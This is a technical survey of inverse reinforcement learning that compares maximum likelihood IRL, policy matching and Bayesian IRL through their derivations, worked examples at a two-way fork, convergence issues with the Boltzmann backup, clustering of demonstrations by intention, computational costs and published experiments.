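Maximum likelihood IRL (MLIRL), which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published in 2011, searches for the reward weights that make the expert's recorded choices most probable, whereas policy matching measures the squared error between the learned policy and the expert's. MLIRL follows a gradient, as policy matching does, and shares Bayesian IRL's assumption that the expert randomises each action separately. It uses no prior and returns a single set of weights.

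### The algorithm

MLIRL works as follows:

1. Start from random weights θ.
2. Run 100 sweeps of value iteration for θ, passing back the Boltzmann average of the next state's action values instead of their maximum. This gives Q and the Boltzmann policy π_θ.
3. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood, Σᵢ wᵢ Σ ln π_θ(a|s), where the inner sum runs over the state-action pairs of trajectory i and wᵢ counts how often that trajectory occurred.
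4. Move θ a small step along the gradient and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of iterations.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set β to 0.5. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first author's doctoral thesis, used 0.75.

A hundred sweeps amount to planning 100 steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, rewards beyond those steps make up about 0.003% of the value of a constant reward. With γ = 0.99, they make up 37%, so the number of sweeps becomes part of the model of the expert.

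### The gradient through the averaged backup

Differentiating the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula gives, for trajectories that each occurred once,

∂ln L/∂θₖ = β Σₜ [∂Q(sₜ,aₜ)/∂θₖ − Σ_b π_θ(b|sₜ) ∂Q(sₜ,b)/∂θₖ].

A weight should rise if it helps the actions the expert took more than it helps the average action in the same states. The derivative of Q comes from differentiating each sweep of value iteration:

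∂Q(s,a)/∂θₖ = φₖ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ∂V(s′)/∂θₖ.

The averaged value V(s) = Σₐ π_θ(a|s)Q(s,a) depends on the weights in two ways, because both the action values and the probabilities change. Vroman computes the two effects separately. Substituting the derivative of the Boltzmann policy combines them:

∂V(s)/∂θₖ = Σₐ π_θ(a|s) [1 + β(Q(s,a) − V(s))] ∂Q(s,a)/∂θₖ.

A program can therefore update the derivatives along with the values in each sweep. With k weights, this takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as planning alone.

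Under the maximum backup, the best action's derivative would have coefficient 1 and the others 0. Here the coefficients still sum to 1, but an action's coefficient is negative if its value is more than 1/β below the average. For example, if a state's two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β = 5, raising the worse action's value from 0 to 0.1 lowers the state's value from 0.993 to 0.990, because the expert chooses that action more often and still loses 0.9 each time.

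The averaged backup removes the non-differentiable points that caused problems for policy matching. In the fork example, the planner's tie-break had decided which of the two exits got a reward. With the Boltzmann average, both exits have the same derivative, 0.45, at the zero reward, so MLIRL raises their rewards together.

### One step at the fork

At the original fork, the second state has only one action, so the average and the maximum agree. The expert went right eight times out of ten. At θ = (0, 0) with β = 1, each direction has probability 0.5 and the log-likelihood is 10 ln 0.5 = −6.93. Its derivative with respect to d = 0.9θ₂ − θ₁ is 8 − 10 × 0.5 = 3, so the gradient is

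3 × (−1, 0.9) = (−3, 2.7).

A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.3, 0.27). The difference d becomes 0.543, the probability of going right rises to 0.63, and the log-likelihood rises to −5.67. A second step raises the log-likelihood to −5.26. The maximum is −5.00, which the method approaches at weights of about (−0.77, 0.69). Other weights on the line d = 1.386 fit equally well, but gradient ascent approaches these because it started at zero.

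### Two answers to the same planning problem

Both the 2011 paper and Vroman in 2014 treated the convergence of the Boltzmann-average backup over an infinite horizon as an open question. Later work showed that value iteration with this backup can fail to converge and that the equations can have more than one solution.

Ordinary value iteration converges because the maximum is a non-expansion, meaning that it never changes by more than the largest change in any action value. Discounting then shrinks the error in every sweep. The Boltzmann average lacks this property because of the negative coefficients above. With two actions, it can magnify a change by a factor of up to about 1.2, whatever the value of β. Discounting still outweighs this magnification if γ is below 0.83, so a two-action problem then has exactly one solution. The factor can be larger with more actions.

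Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believed to be the first example of an MDP with two solutions. The MDP has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, and both solutions exist at β = 16.55. Littman also co-wrote the MLIRL paper.

An even simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert can leave, which ends the run with reward 0, or stay, which gives reward 0.2 and returns it to the same choice. Let γ = 0.98 and β = 1. If the expert will almost always stay in future, staying is worth 9.98, and at that value it does almost always stay. If the expert will soon leave by mistake, staying is worth only 0.52, and at that value it leaves 37% of the time. Both values satisfy the equations. Value iteration converges to 0.52 if it starts from zero and to 9.98 if it starts from a high value.

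This can disrupt a search over rewards. If the reward for staying is 0.29, value iteration from zero converges to an expert that stays 75% of the time. At 0.31 the lower solution no longer exists, and value iteration converges to an expert that almost never leaves. The likelihood at convergence would therefore jump between two nearly identical rewards. MLIRL avoids the jump by stopping after 100 sweeps, but the result then depends on the number of sweeps, because 100 are too few to converge at 0.31.

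Such cases seem to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman tested value iteration with the Boltzmann average on 200 random MDPs. It failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on eight of them, and three of the MDPs had more than one solution.

Later results bound the error but do not restore a unique solution. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, proved that the values eventually lie within ln|A|/(β(1−γ)) of the optimal ones. With four actions, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 28, which is uninformative when rewards between −1 and 1 produce values of at most 10 in magnitude. They also proved convergence to the optimal values if β grows to infinity during the iteration, but this turns the average into a maximum and removes the smoothness that MLIRL needs. Lee and Na (2024), in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence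 of Q-Learning*, likewise show that Q-learning with the Boltzmann average converges to a region around the optimal values, and that this region shrinks as β rises.

The log-sum-exp backup does not have this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proves that it always has exactly one solution, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) builds on the same property. Asadi and Littman propose a variant called mellowmax, which subtracts (1/β) ln n for a state with n actions, and they name MLIRL as a method that could use it. If every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, mellowmax lowers all values by the same constant, so a Boltzmann policy with the same β gives the same probabilities under either backup.

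### An expert that never errs

If the expert goes right all ten times, the likelihood at the fork has no maximum, so gradient ascent never converges. With a step of 0.1, d reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million. As with policy matching, the size of the weights depends only on when the program stops.

The same thing happens in larger problems whenever some reward makes every recorded action strictly the best in its state. Multiplying that reward by larger and larger constants pushes the likelihood towards 1.

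One remedy is to fix the size of the weights. Ratia and colleagues require them to be non-negative and to add up to 1. At the fork, the best weights for the faultless expert are then (0, 1). Under this constraint, β can no longer be chosen arbitrarily. With β = 1, the probability of going right cannot exceed 0.71, so the method returns (0, 1) for the original expert too, although that expert went left twice. With β = 5, it can match the frequency of 0.8 exactly, at weights of about (0.33, 0.67).

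A prior is a gentler remedy. With independent normal priors of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable weights after ten moves to the right are (−1.14, 1.02), which give a probability of 0.89. The difference d grows with the evidence, from 2.1 after ten moves to the right to 3.8 after 100. The prior also selects one point on the line of equally good solutions. But it also pulls the estimate towards indifference. For the expert that went right eight times out of ten, the fitted probability falls from 0.80 to 0.74.

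### An earlier likelihood gradient

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already maximised the likelihood by gradient ascent, using the optimal values Q* instead of averaged ones. They needed a posterior over rewards to choose the states in which to ask the expert for more demonstrations. On a grid with 100 states, PolicyWalk needed about 12,000 samples, each with its own planning problem. Lopes and colleagues instead took about 50 gradient steps to a peak of the likelihood and drew 20 samples around it, which required solving about 70 planning problems.

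To differentiate Q*, they write it in terms of an optimal policy π:

Q*ₐ = rₐ + γPₐ(I − γP^π)⁻¹r_π,

where rₐ holds the rewards for action a in each state and r_π the average rewards under π. They then differentiate as though π did not depend on the reward. This is the inversion method that Ratia and colleagues tested against Neu and Szepesvári's repeated substitution, and they call its premise the independence assumption. Both methods solve the same linear system.

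For one feature φ, Neu and Szepesvári's derivative ψ satisfies

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), where v(s) = Σ_b π(b|s) ψ(s,b).

Averaging the first equation over the actions of π gives v = φ_π + γP^π v, so v = (I − γP^π)⁻¹φ_π. Putting this back into the first equation gives

ψₐ = φₐ + γPₐ(I − γP^π)⁻¹φ_π,

which is exactly what Lopes and colleagues get by holding π fixed and replacing the reward with the feature. If the optimal policy is unique, a small enough change in the reward leaves it as it was, so the independence assumption is true and the derivative is exact. Any difference in the numbers has to come from ties, rounding or stopping the repeated substitution early.

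### Squared error and cross-entropy

Ratia and colleagues also show how close maximum likelihood is to policy matching. Grouping the recorded choices by state turns the average log-likelihood into

Σₛ μ̂(s) Σₐ π̂(a|s) ln π_θ(a|s),

where μ̂ and π̂ are the same visit and action frequencies as in the policy-matching loss. With a minus sign in front, this is the cross-entropy between the expert's frequencies and the learned policy. Maximum likelihood is therefore policy matching with cross-entropy in place of squared error, provided that both use the same backup. If some reward reproduces the frequencies exactly, it is optimal under both losses.

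The choice of loss affects the search. At the fork, the derivative of the squared error with respect to d is 4(p − 0.8)p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going right. For cross-entropy it is p − 0.8. If the current weights give p = 0.01, the derivative is −0.03 for the squared error and −0.79 for cross-entropy. Policy matching therefore hits a plateau when the policy is confidently wrong, whereas maximum likelihood corrects such a policy quickly.

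Cross-entropy is also more sensitive than squared error to rare events. Squared error is at most 2 for a single decision, but the cross-entropy of an action grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero. One recording error can therefore have a large effect on the fit.

Maximum likelihood is also MAP estimation with a flat prior, as Lopes and colleagues point out, because multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not move its peak. However, a flat prior over a limited range restricts the estimate to that range. For example, if both rewards at the fork must lie between −1 and 1, the estimate for the faultless expert is the corner (−1, 1).

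Vroman proves that the expected gradient is zero at the expert's true reward if the expert follows the model. For each state, the expected derivative of ln π_θ(a|s) is the sum of the derivatives of the action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Gradient ascent can therefore stop at the true reward, but the proof does not rule out stopping at a worse reward.

### Tests with a single expert

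Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first illustrated MLIRL on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. The learner received one trajectory, in which the expert took a shortest path to the goal and avoided the puddles. The three features were ground, puddle and goal. MLIRL gave the goal the highest reward and puddles the lowest, and the fitted policy produced the observed path with probability 0.17.

The single path does not show that the expert dislikes puddles, since an expert that ignored them might have taken a dry route by chance. Maximum likelihood still favours a dislike of puddles, because a dislike makes the observed route more probable. If half of the shortest paths were dry, an indifferent expert would take a dry one half the time, so the evidence for a dislike would be weak, but the method does not measure how weak it is.

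The main test used a 16-by-16 grid, divided into 16 square blocks with one feature each. Moves had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The expert followed an optimal policy for randomly chosen weights, and each trajectory had at most 60 steps. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared MLIRL with six other methods:

- policy matching
- maximum entropy IRL
- the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm
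- MWAL and LPAL, which look for a policy that outperforms the expert under the learner's own weights
- LPIRL, a new variant of LPAL that also returns reward weights

With 30 or more trajectories, MLIRL's policy obtained the highest average reward over five repetitions, and LPAL and LPIRL also did well. Methods that assigned the demonstrations a higher probability mostly obtained higher rewards too, which supports likelihood as a measure of fit in this setting.

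However, the comparison may have favoured MLIRL. When a method returned a reward instead of a policy, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula to turn the reward into a policy, so the size of the reward weights determined how random the policy was. With an optimal expert, MLIRL's weights tend to keep growing and its policy becomes nearly deterministic. A method that limits the size of its weights gets a noisier policy even if it ranks every action correctly.

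MLIRL had earlier outperformed policy matching, but when Vroman repeated the test in 2014 with β = 0.75 and 1,000 iterations for most methods, the two performed equally well and better than the rest. Vroman also tried several numbers of iterations and kept the one that gave the best results. This choice matters when the likelihood has no maximum.

### Clustering demonstrations by intention

So far, all the demonstrations have come from an expert with one reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues were mainly interested in unlabelled demonstrations from people with different intentions. In a railway station, for example, some people buy tickets and go to their trains, while others wait to meet somebody. A single reward fitted to both groups may not describe either of them.

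Their method assumes K intentions, each with reward weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the trajectories. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels that link trajectories to intentions. The algorithm is:

1. Choose random values for ρ₁, …, ρ_K and θ₁, …, θ_K.
2. For each trajectory i and intention j, compute zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π π_θⱼ(a|s) / Zᵢ, where the product runs over the state-action pairs of the trajectory and Zᵢ makes the probabilities for that trajectory add up to 1.
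3. Set each share ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all the trajectories.
4. Fit each θⱼ by running MLIRL on all the trajectories, with weight zᵢⱼ on trajectory i.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

Steps 3 and 4 together maximise the expected log-likelihood,

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ln ρⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ln P(trajectory i | θⱼ).

The shares appear only in the first sum and the reward weights only in the second, so the algorithm can fit them separately. For each intention, the second sum is the weighted log-likelihood that MLIRL already maximises. The transition probabilities are the same for every intention and cancel in step 2.

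Suppose the algorithm's current estimate has two intentions with equal shares, and a person at the fork goes right with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.3 under the second. One person's four runs, recorded as a single trajectory, go right three times and left once. This trajectory has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 under the first intention and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 under the second. It therefore counts as 0.84 of a trajectory when the algorithm refits the first intention and 0.16 when it refits the second.

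Clustering needs several informative choices per trajectory. If the ten runs at the fork are ten separate trajectories, their probability is 0.0067 whether they come from one expert who goes right 80% of the time or from a population in which 80% of experts always go right and 20% always go left, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from these data.

For a new trajectory, the apprentice computes the probability of each intention by Bayes' rule, averages the K rewards with those probabilities and plans with the average reward. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean, averaging is justified because a policy's value is linear in the reward. But the rewards must be on a common scale, which maximum likelihood does not guarantee. Suppose there are two intentions, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Under the first reward, going right is better by 1, and under the second, going left is better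 by 5. The average reward favours left. If gradient ascent for the second intention had stopped earlier, when left was better by only 2, the average would favour right.

### Tests with several experts

On the puddle grid, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used five trajectories from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set K to 5 and ran ten iterations of EM. The algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies of them, and it assigned all the unambiguous trajectories correctly. After the first iteration, it put the probability that one of the indifferent expert's paths came from the puddle-avoider at 0.3, which is reasonable because either expert might have taken that route. The researchers matched the clusters to the experts by hand.

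The second test used a simulated motorway with three lanes, an off-road strip on each side and other cars. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits. A person drove in four styles: "safe" avoided both collisions and the off-road strips, "student" avoided only collisions, "demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "nasty" hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The apprentice then saw a new trajectory in the student style and had to drive well by that driver's standards.

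Any IRL method can take the place of MLIRL in step 4. In 2011, MLIRL and maximum entropy worked best there. Clustering with either also beat learning from the new trajectory alone and pooling all the demonstrations as if they came from one expert. Vroman later repeated the test with 12 training trajectories, three per style, and measured how much value the apprentice lost compared with the student's own policy:

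| Method | Mean value lost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EM with MLIRL | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| EM with maximum entropy | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| EM with LPAL | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| One reward for all demonstrations | 1.45 | not given |
| EM with projection | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| EM with "policy gradient" | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| EM with LPIRL | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| EM with MWAL | 1.78 | 0.01 |

Four of the clustering methods did worse than no clustering. EM is guaranteed not to reduce the likelihood only if step 4 does not reduce the weighted likelihood, and methods that optimise a different objective can reduce it. The two likelihood methods did much better than the rest, but the standard deviations are based on only ten runs of the algorithms with one driver and one target style.

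Even with MLIRL, EM can stop at a local maximum, and the user has to choose K, the number of intentions. Vroman points to later Bayesian methods that infer K from the data.

The clustering also assumes that each trajectory has a single intention throughout. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet relax this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*. They give the example of a driver heading for the motorway who changes route when an electronic toll comes into force. Their model lets the reward switch at any step, with a probability that can depend on features of the state, and EM estimates the switching probabilities along with the rewards. The model keeps the Boltzmann-average backup, and the 2011 method is the special case without switching. They report better results than the 2011 method on synthetic and real data.

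## Choosing among the three methods

All three methods need demonstrations, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a value of β. The table compares their original versions for a reward with k weights.

| | Bayesian IRL | Policy matching | Maximum likelihood IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Boltzmann formula stands for | The observer's confidence in the expert | A smooth substitute for an optimal policy | The way the expert chooses |
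| Action values | Q* | Q* | Boltzmann-average backup |
| Reward | One number per state | Any differentiable function of the weights | Linear in the features |
| Objective | Prior times likelihood | Squared error against the expert's action frequencies | Likelihood |
| Output | Samples from a distribution | One set of weights | One set of weights |
| Planning per iteration | Only if the proposed reward changes the optimal policy | Full planning, plus one policy evaluation per weight | 100 sweeps for the values and for each weight's derivatives |
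| Memory beyond the transition table | Inverse matrix, current policy, samples | Derivatives; a k-by-k matrix for the natural gradient | Derivatives |
| Settings to choose | Prior, β, grid spacing, number of samples | β, step size, iterations, type of gradient | β, step size, iterations, sweeps |
| Guarantees | The walk converges to the posterior | The gradient exists almost everywhere | The expected gradient is zero at the true reward if the model is right |

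Users can mix many of these choices. Lopes and colleagues, for instance, combined the likelihood with Q*. Choi and Kim proved that policy matching is also a form of MAP estimation, with a flat prior and the exponential of the negative squared error in place of the likelihood. A user of policy matching can therefore penalise implausible weights and interpret the penalty as a prior.

Choi and Kim (2014) report in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that accuracy is sensitive to the choice of β. They give β its own prior and infer it together with the reward. Since the likelihood depends only on the product βQ, this approach relies on the prior over rewards to fix their scale.

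### The operations in one iteration

A 24-by-24 grid with four actions, 36 reward weights and γ = 0.99 has 576 states. Its full transition table has 576 × 576 × 4, or about 1.33 million, entries, and one sweep of value iteration over the full table multiplies each entry once. Most entries are zero because each action leads to at most four cells, so a program that skips the zeros needs only about 9,200 multiplications per sweep.

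Policy matching first computes Q*. Reducing the error in Q* by a factor of a thousand takes 688 sweeps, or 913 million multiplications with the full transition table. Inverting I − γP^π takes roughly 576³, or 191 million, multiplications. Using the inverse to compute the derivatives of the 2,304 action values with respect to the 36 weights takes another 60 million. If the program uses repeated substitution instead of inverting the matrix, it needs 688 more sweeps for each weight.

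Maximum likelihood IRL runs 100 sweeps for the values and for each of the 36 sets of derivatives. PolicyWalk, the sampler for Bayesian IRL, can store the same derivatives as policy matching. Each proposal changes one weight, so updating each action value takes one multiplication. The sampler needs policy iteration and a new inverse only when another action becomes better than the current policy's.

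| Step | Multiplications, full table | Multiplications, zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, proposal that keeps the policy | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Bayesian IRL, each round of policy iteration | 251 million | 203 million |
| Policy matching with inversion | 1.16 billion | 210 million |
| Policy matching with repeated substitution | 33.8 billion | 234 million |
| Maximum likelihood IRL | 4.9 billion | 43 million |

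Skipping the zeros hardly speeds up inversion, because the inverse matrix has few zeros even when the transition table has many. Maximum likelihood IRL needs relatively few multiplications in the last column mainly because it stops after 100 sweeps. With 688 sweeps, it would need 293 million multiplications.

The natural gradient adds only about 3 million multiplications to an iteration of policy matching with 36 weights. With 576 weights, forming and inverting the matrix G adds about a billion multiplications or more, which increases the computation per iteration by roughly half.

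A method's total computation depends on the number of steps as well as the computation per step, and the methods need very different numbers of steps. In a sailing test by Ratia and colleagues, the gradient methods converged in about 40 iterations. With that many iterations, policy matching with inversion would take 47 billion multiplications on the full table. PolicyWalk would take about 500 billion if it ran for 10,000 steps, one in ten steps changed the policy, and each change required two rounds of policy iteration. Bajgar and colleagues also identify repeated planning, perhaps thousands of times, as the main computational obstacle to Bayesian IRL.

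Memory is not a problem at this size. The full transition table takes about 11 megabytes and the inverse matrix under 3. Choi and Kim's method of reusing old policies needs more care because its general form stores a 2,304-by-2,304 matrix of about 42 megabytes for every policy. Writing the same conditions in terms of the 36 weights reduces each matrix to under 1 megabyte.

### Grids with 36 to 1,024 weights

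In 2011 Choi and Kim tested policy matching, Bayesian IRL and their own MAP method on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells. They divided each grid into square regions with one weight per region and drew the true weights at random from a Gaussian distribution. Moves went in a random direction 30% of the time. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert. They averaged the results over ten such sets.

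They did not include maximum likelihood IRL, but MAP estimation with a uniform prior is close to it. MAP estimation then maximises the same kind of likelihood within the prior's range, but uses Q* instead of averaged values. The table shows the policy loss, with the number of weights at the top of each column. The first three columns are for the smaller grid.

| Method | 36 | 144 | 576 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
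|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, natural gradient | 2.49 | 8.97 | 8.74 | 1.08 | 12.84 | 10.97 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 1.38 | 0.80 | none | 0.35 | 2.24 | none |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 2.21 | 0.54 | none | 0.50 | 0.90 | none |
| MAP, uniform prior | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 2.17 |
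| MAP, Gaussian prior | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Plain policy matching did better than MAP with a uniform prior in four of the six problems, so these results give no reason to prefer likelihood to squared error. Choi and Kim also ran policy matching with the Gaussian prior. Its losses, in the order of the table, were 0.17, 0.42, 0.37, 0.38, 0.90 and 1.21. These were lower than the losses for the likelihood with the same prior in three problems and higher in the other three.

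The prior made more difference than the loss function. Adding the Gaussian prior reduced the loss of both methods in five of the six problems, and at 1,024 weights it cut MAP's loss from 2.17 to 0.87. But Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same distribution they gave the learner as its prior, and a user would rarely know that distribution.

Choi and Kim conclude that MAP was consistently better than the posterior mean, but their results support this only for the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean had a much lower policy loss at 64 weights, and its weights were closer to the true ones in all four problems with results for both methods. The posterior mean's loss of 2.21 at 36 weights is also suspicious, since its loss was only 0.54 with four times as many weights. The sampler may not have converged, or a few bad runs may have raised the average. The results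 table doesn't include standard errors, which would help to decide between these explanations.

Distance from the true weights is a poor guide to choosing a method. At 576 weights, MAP with the Gaussian prior had an error of 2.40 and maximum margin planning, another method in the comparison, had an error of 2.38, but their policy losses were 0.40 and 13.72. The learned weights also seem to have been no closer to the true weights than zeros. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward of zero everywhere would have had an error of about 2.4. The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, which would make that error 7.6, but the learned weights' errors closely match the standard deviation reading at this and other sizes, which suggests that 0.1 was the standard deviation.

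The Bayesian entries are missing at 576 and 1,024 weights, presumably because sampling took too long. The timing plots cover 80 seconds of computation for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144. MAP converged much sooner than the sampler in both cases, and the gap widened with the number of weights. MAP searches for one point while the sampler estimates a whole distribution, so the comparison shows how much more computation it takes to estimate the distribution, not that the sampler is bad.

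### Narrow passages and a sailing boat

Ratia and colleagues argue that grids with random rewards are too easy, because a learner that finds the best cell will do well whatever else it gets wrong. That criticism applies to Choi and Kim's grids and to the main grid test of maximum likelihood IRL. Ratia and colleagues therefore built two grids in which the route matters. In one, the agent has to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a slightly better corner. In the other, it has to stay on paths to reach a goal. The rewards had 25 and 100 weights.

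Lopes, Montesano and colleagues had proposed the maximum likelihood method used in the comparison. Like policy matching, it uses Q*, so comparing the two tests the choice between likelihood and squared error without different backups also affecting the result.

On the narrow passage, where the expert's value was 0.996, maximum likelihood reached 0.987 and policy matching exceeded 0.95. Policy matching more often stopped at a local minimum, where the apprentice fell into the pit from some states or took a slow way out. On the paths, both methods came close to the expert's value of 0.936.

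The difference was much larger on the sailing task. Maximum likelihood averaged −11.76, the same as the expert to two decimal places, while policy matching averaged −1,630, mostly because of a few moves into the wind.

The loss functions may explain this. Suppose the expert never sails into the wind, but the learned policy does with probability 0.01. The squared error for that action is only 0.01², or 0.0001. The log-likelihood falls by about 0.01, a hundred times as much, so gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down. The maximum likelihood policy still differed from the expert's in about 6% of states, but those differences had no measurable effect on performance.

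The averages for policy matching are also noisy. With other ways of computing the derivative, it averaged −2,035 and −416. If the losses come from upwind moves, which carry a penalty of 100,000 each, these figures correspond to about one such move in 50 voyages and one in 250. Ten runs are too few to rank the variants, although maximum likelihood averaged −11.76 with each of them.

In the same test, computing the derivative by inversion instead of repeated substitution cut the time for 100 iterations of maximum likelihood from 332 seconds to 53, with no loss of reward. On the path-following grid, it cut the time per iteration from 2.98 seconds to 1.14. The time substitution takes is the number of sweeps times the time per sweep. For a fixed discount factor and accuracy, that is polynomial in the number of states, although Ratia and colleagues call it exponential and attribute the difference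 to that.

Approximating the derivative by looking only one step ahead reduced the time on the sailing task to 35 seconds and left the result for maximum likelihood unchanged. On the narrow passage, it made policy matching get stuck more often. A user who needs speed could start with this approximation and switch to the exact derivative for the last iterations.

### Parsing sentences

Neu and Szepesvári applied policy matching to the larger problem of training a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each state is a partly built parse tree, each action expands one node by a grammar rule, and the experts are the people who annotated a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The reward has 3,392 weights, one for each rule that combines two parts of a sentence. Planning means finding the tree with the highest total score. In doing so, the parser also finds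 the best subtree for each alternative action, so computing the derivatives takes little extra work.

They limited the sentences to 15 words and measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. An ordinary grammar with rule probabilities estimated from counts scored 84.47% on the usual test set. Policy matching raised this to 88.58%, maximum margin planning to 88.11% and maximum entropy IRL to 87.69%.

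Neu and Szepesvári then repeated the experiment with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The baseline rose to 86.12%, while policy matching scored 88.46% and maximum entropy 88.16%. Policy matching's lead over maximum entropy shrank from 0.89 points to 0.30 and was no longer statistically significant. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.65 across folds. Ten folds could easily miss a small real difference, but they do show that the single test set exaggerated the gap.

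Tuning mattered about as much as the choice of method. When the step size shrank in proportion to 1/n after n passes through the data, maximum entropy beat policy matching by 87.20% to 86.82% on the usual test set. When it shrank in proportion to 1/√n, policy matching won by 88.03% to 87.26%. In cross-validation, penalizing large weights also raised policy matching's share of perfectly parsed sentences from 48.9% to 52.8% and cut the standard deviation from 5.4 points to 2.0.

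A hundred passes took about eight hours for maximum margin planning, 10% longer for policy matching and 13 hours for maximum entropy. The study did not include Bayesian IRL or maximum likelihood IRL, and the results labelled "maximum likelihood" are those of the ordinary grammar.

### Why natural gradients did well in 2007 and badly in 2011

In 2007 Neu and Szepesvári found natural gradients robust, while in 2011 Choi and Kim found that they had up to seventeen times the policy loss of plain ones. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

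| | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 100 | 576 or 1,024 |
| Weights | 5 | 36 to 1,024 |
| Features | Essentially random | 1 inside a region, 0 outside |
| Recorded decisions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Decisions per weight | 200 | 14 down to 0.5 |
| Step size | Tuned by hand | Not reported |
| Measure | Squared error in the policy | Value lost under the true reward |

The details of the 2007 results resolve part of the conflict. The natural gradient was clearly better only after Neu and Szepesvári had mixed or perturbed the features. On the original features, the plain gradient did better with few demonstrations, and the natural gradient became slightly better as the number of demonstrations grew. The regions in the 2011 grids do not overlap and all have the same scale, so they resemble the original features, where the natural gradient had little to correct.

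That accounts for the lack of an advantage but not for losses as high as 12.84. Choi and Kim suggest that the measure of policy change becomes ineffective when there are many weights. This is likely because the natural gradient takes long steps in directions that barely affect the policy. Suppose one unit of weight A changes the policy by 1, one unit of weight B changes it by 0.01, and each could remove a policy error of 0.05. The plain gradient is 0.05 for A and 0.0005 for B. The natural gradient divides these by the squared sensitivities, 1 and 0.0001, and gets 0.05 and 5. Weight B, which affects the policy less, therefore moves a hundred times as far as A, well beyond the range in which the linear approximation holds.

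A problem with five features that cover the whole grid probably has few directions this weak, but one with hundreds of regions, many of them far from the expert's route, probably has a lot. The regions also make G singular at every step, because raising all the weights equally adds a constant to the reward and never changes the policy. The program therefore needs a threshold for treating tiny numbers in G as zero, and a poor threshold can cause very long steps.

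The difference in how success was measured may have widened the gap. In 2007, a wrong action in a state the expert rarely visited added little to the error. In 2011, the same mistake could send the apprentice to the wrong region permanently, and with γ = 0.99 the lost rewards add up over hundreds of steps.

The weights that the two gradients found in 2011 were about equally far from the true ones, at 16.83 and 16.60 for the 576-weight problem, which does not fit a simple explanation based on exploding weights. The natural gradient must have favoured the wrong regions rather than made its weights too large overall. Nobody has rerun the 2011 problems with damping or a different threshold, so the mechanism remains a conjecture. Squared error itself can work with many weights, since the parser study used it with 3,392 weights and a plain gradient rescaled at each step.

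### A choice for each kind of user

Maximum likelihood with Q* and inversion is a good first choice for an apprentice that will act in the expert's own environment, provided a weak prior centred on zero is added. This combination is fast, has a finite solution even if the expert never errs, and did well in Choi and Kim's grids and in the sailing task. The case for it is strongest when a rare wrong action would be disastrous. The search can end at a local maximum, so it is advisable to run it from several starting points.

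Policy matching suits records that contain actions the expert took by mistake, because squared error limits the influence of each one. The plain gradient with a penalty on large weights is the safer version. If the features have very different scales, the user should rescale them first. The natural gradient is worth trying, with some damping, when there are only a few weights.

Bayesian IRL is the best choice for users who need to know how uncertain the reward is, for example to plan cautiously in a changed environment or to decide where to ask for more demonstrations. PolicyWalk is practical for small problems, up to perhaps a hundred weights. ValueWalk, a faster sampler from Bajgar and colleagues, proposes action values and calculates the reward from them with the Bellman equation, which takes one backup instead of a full round of planning. In their discrete tests, it scaled better than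 PolicyWalk.

If the demonstrations come from people with different aims, the clustering version of maximum likelihood IRL is the natural choice. It needs the probability of each trajectory under each reward, which policy matching is not designed to maximise. A user who worries about the averaged backup's multiple solutions can replace it with Q*.

These recommendations rest on thin evidence. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues could not include Bayesian IRL in their tests, and none of the other comparisons ran all three original methods together. In each study, at least one author had helped develop the method that won on the main measure, and authors usually know best how to tune their own methods. When Vroman repeated the 2011 grid test, maximum likelihood no longer led policy matching, which suggests that such wins can be fragile.

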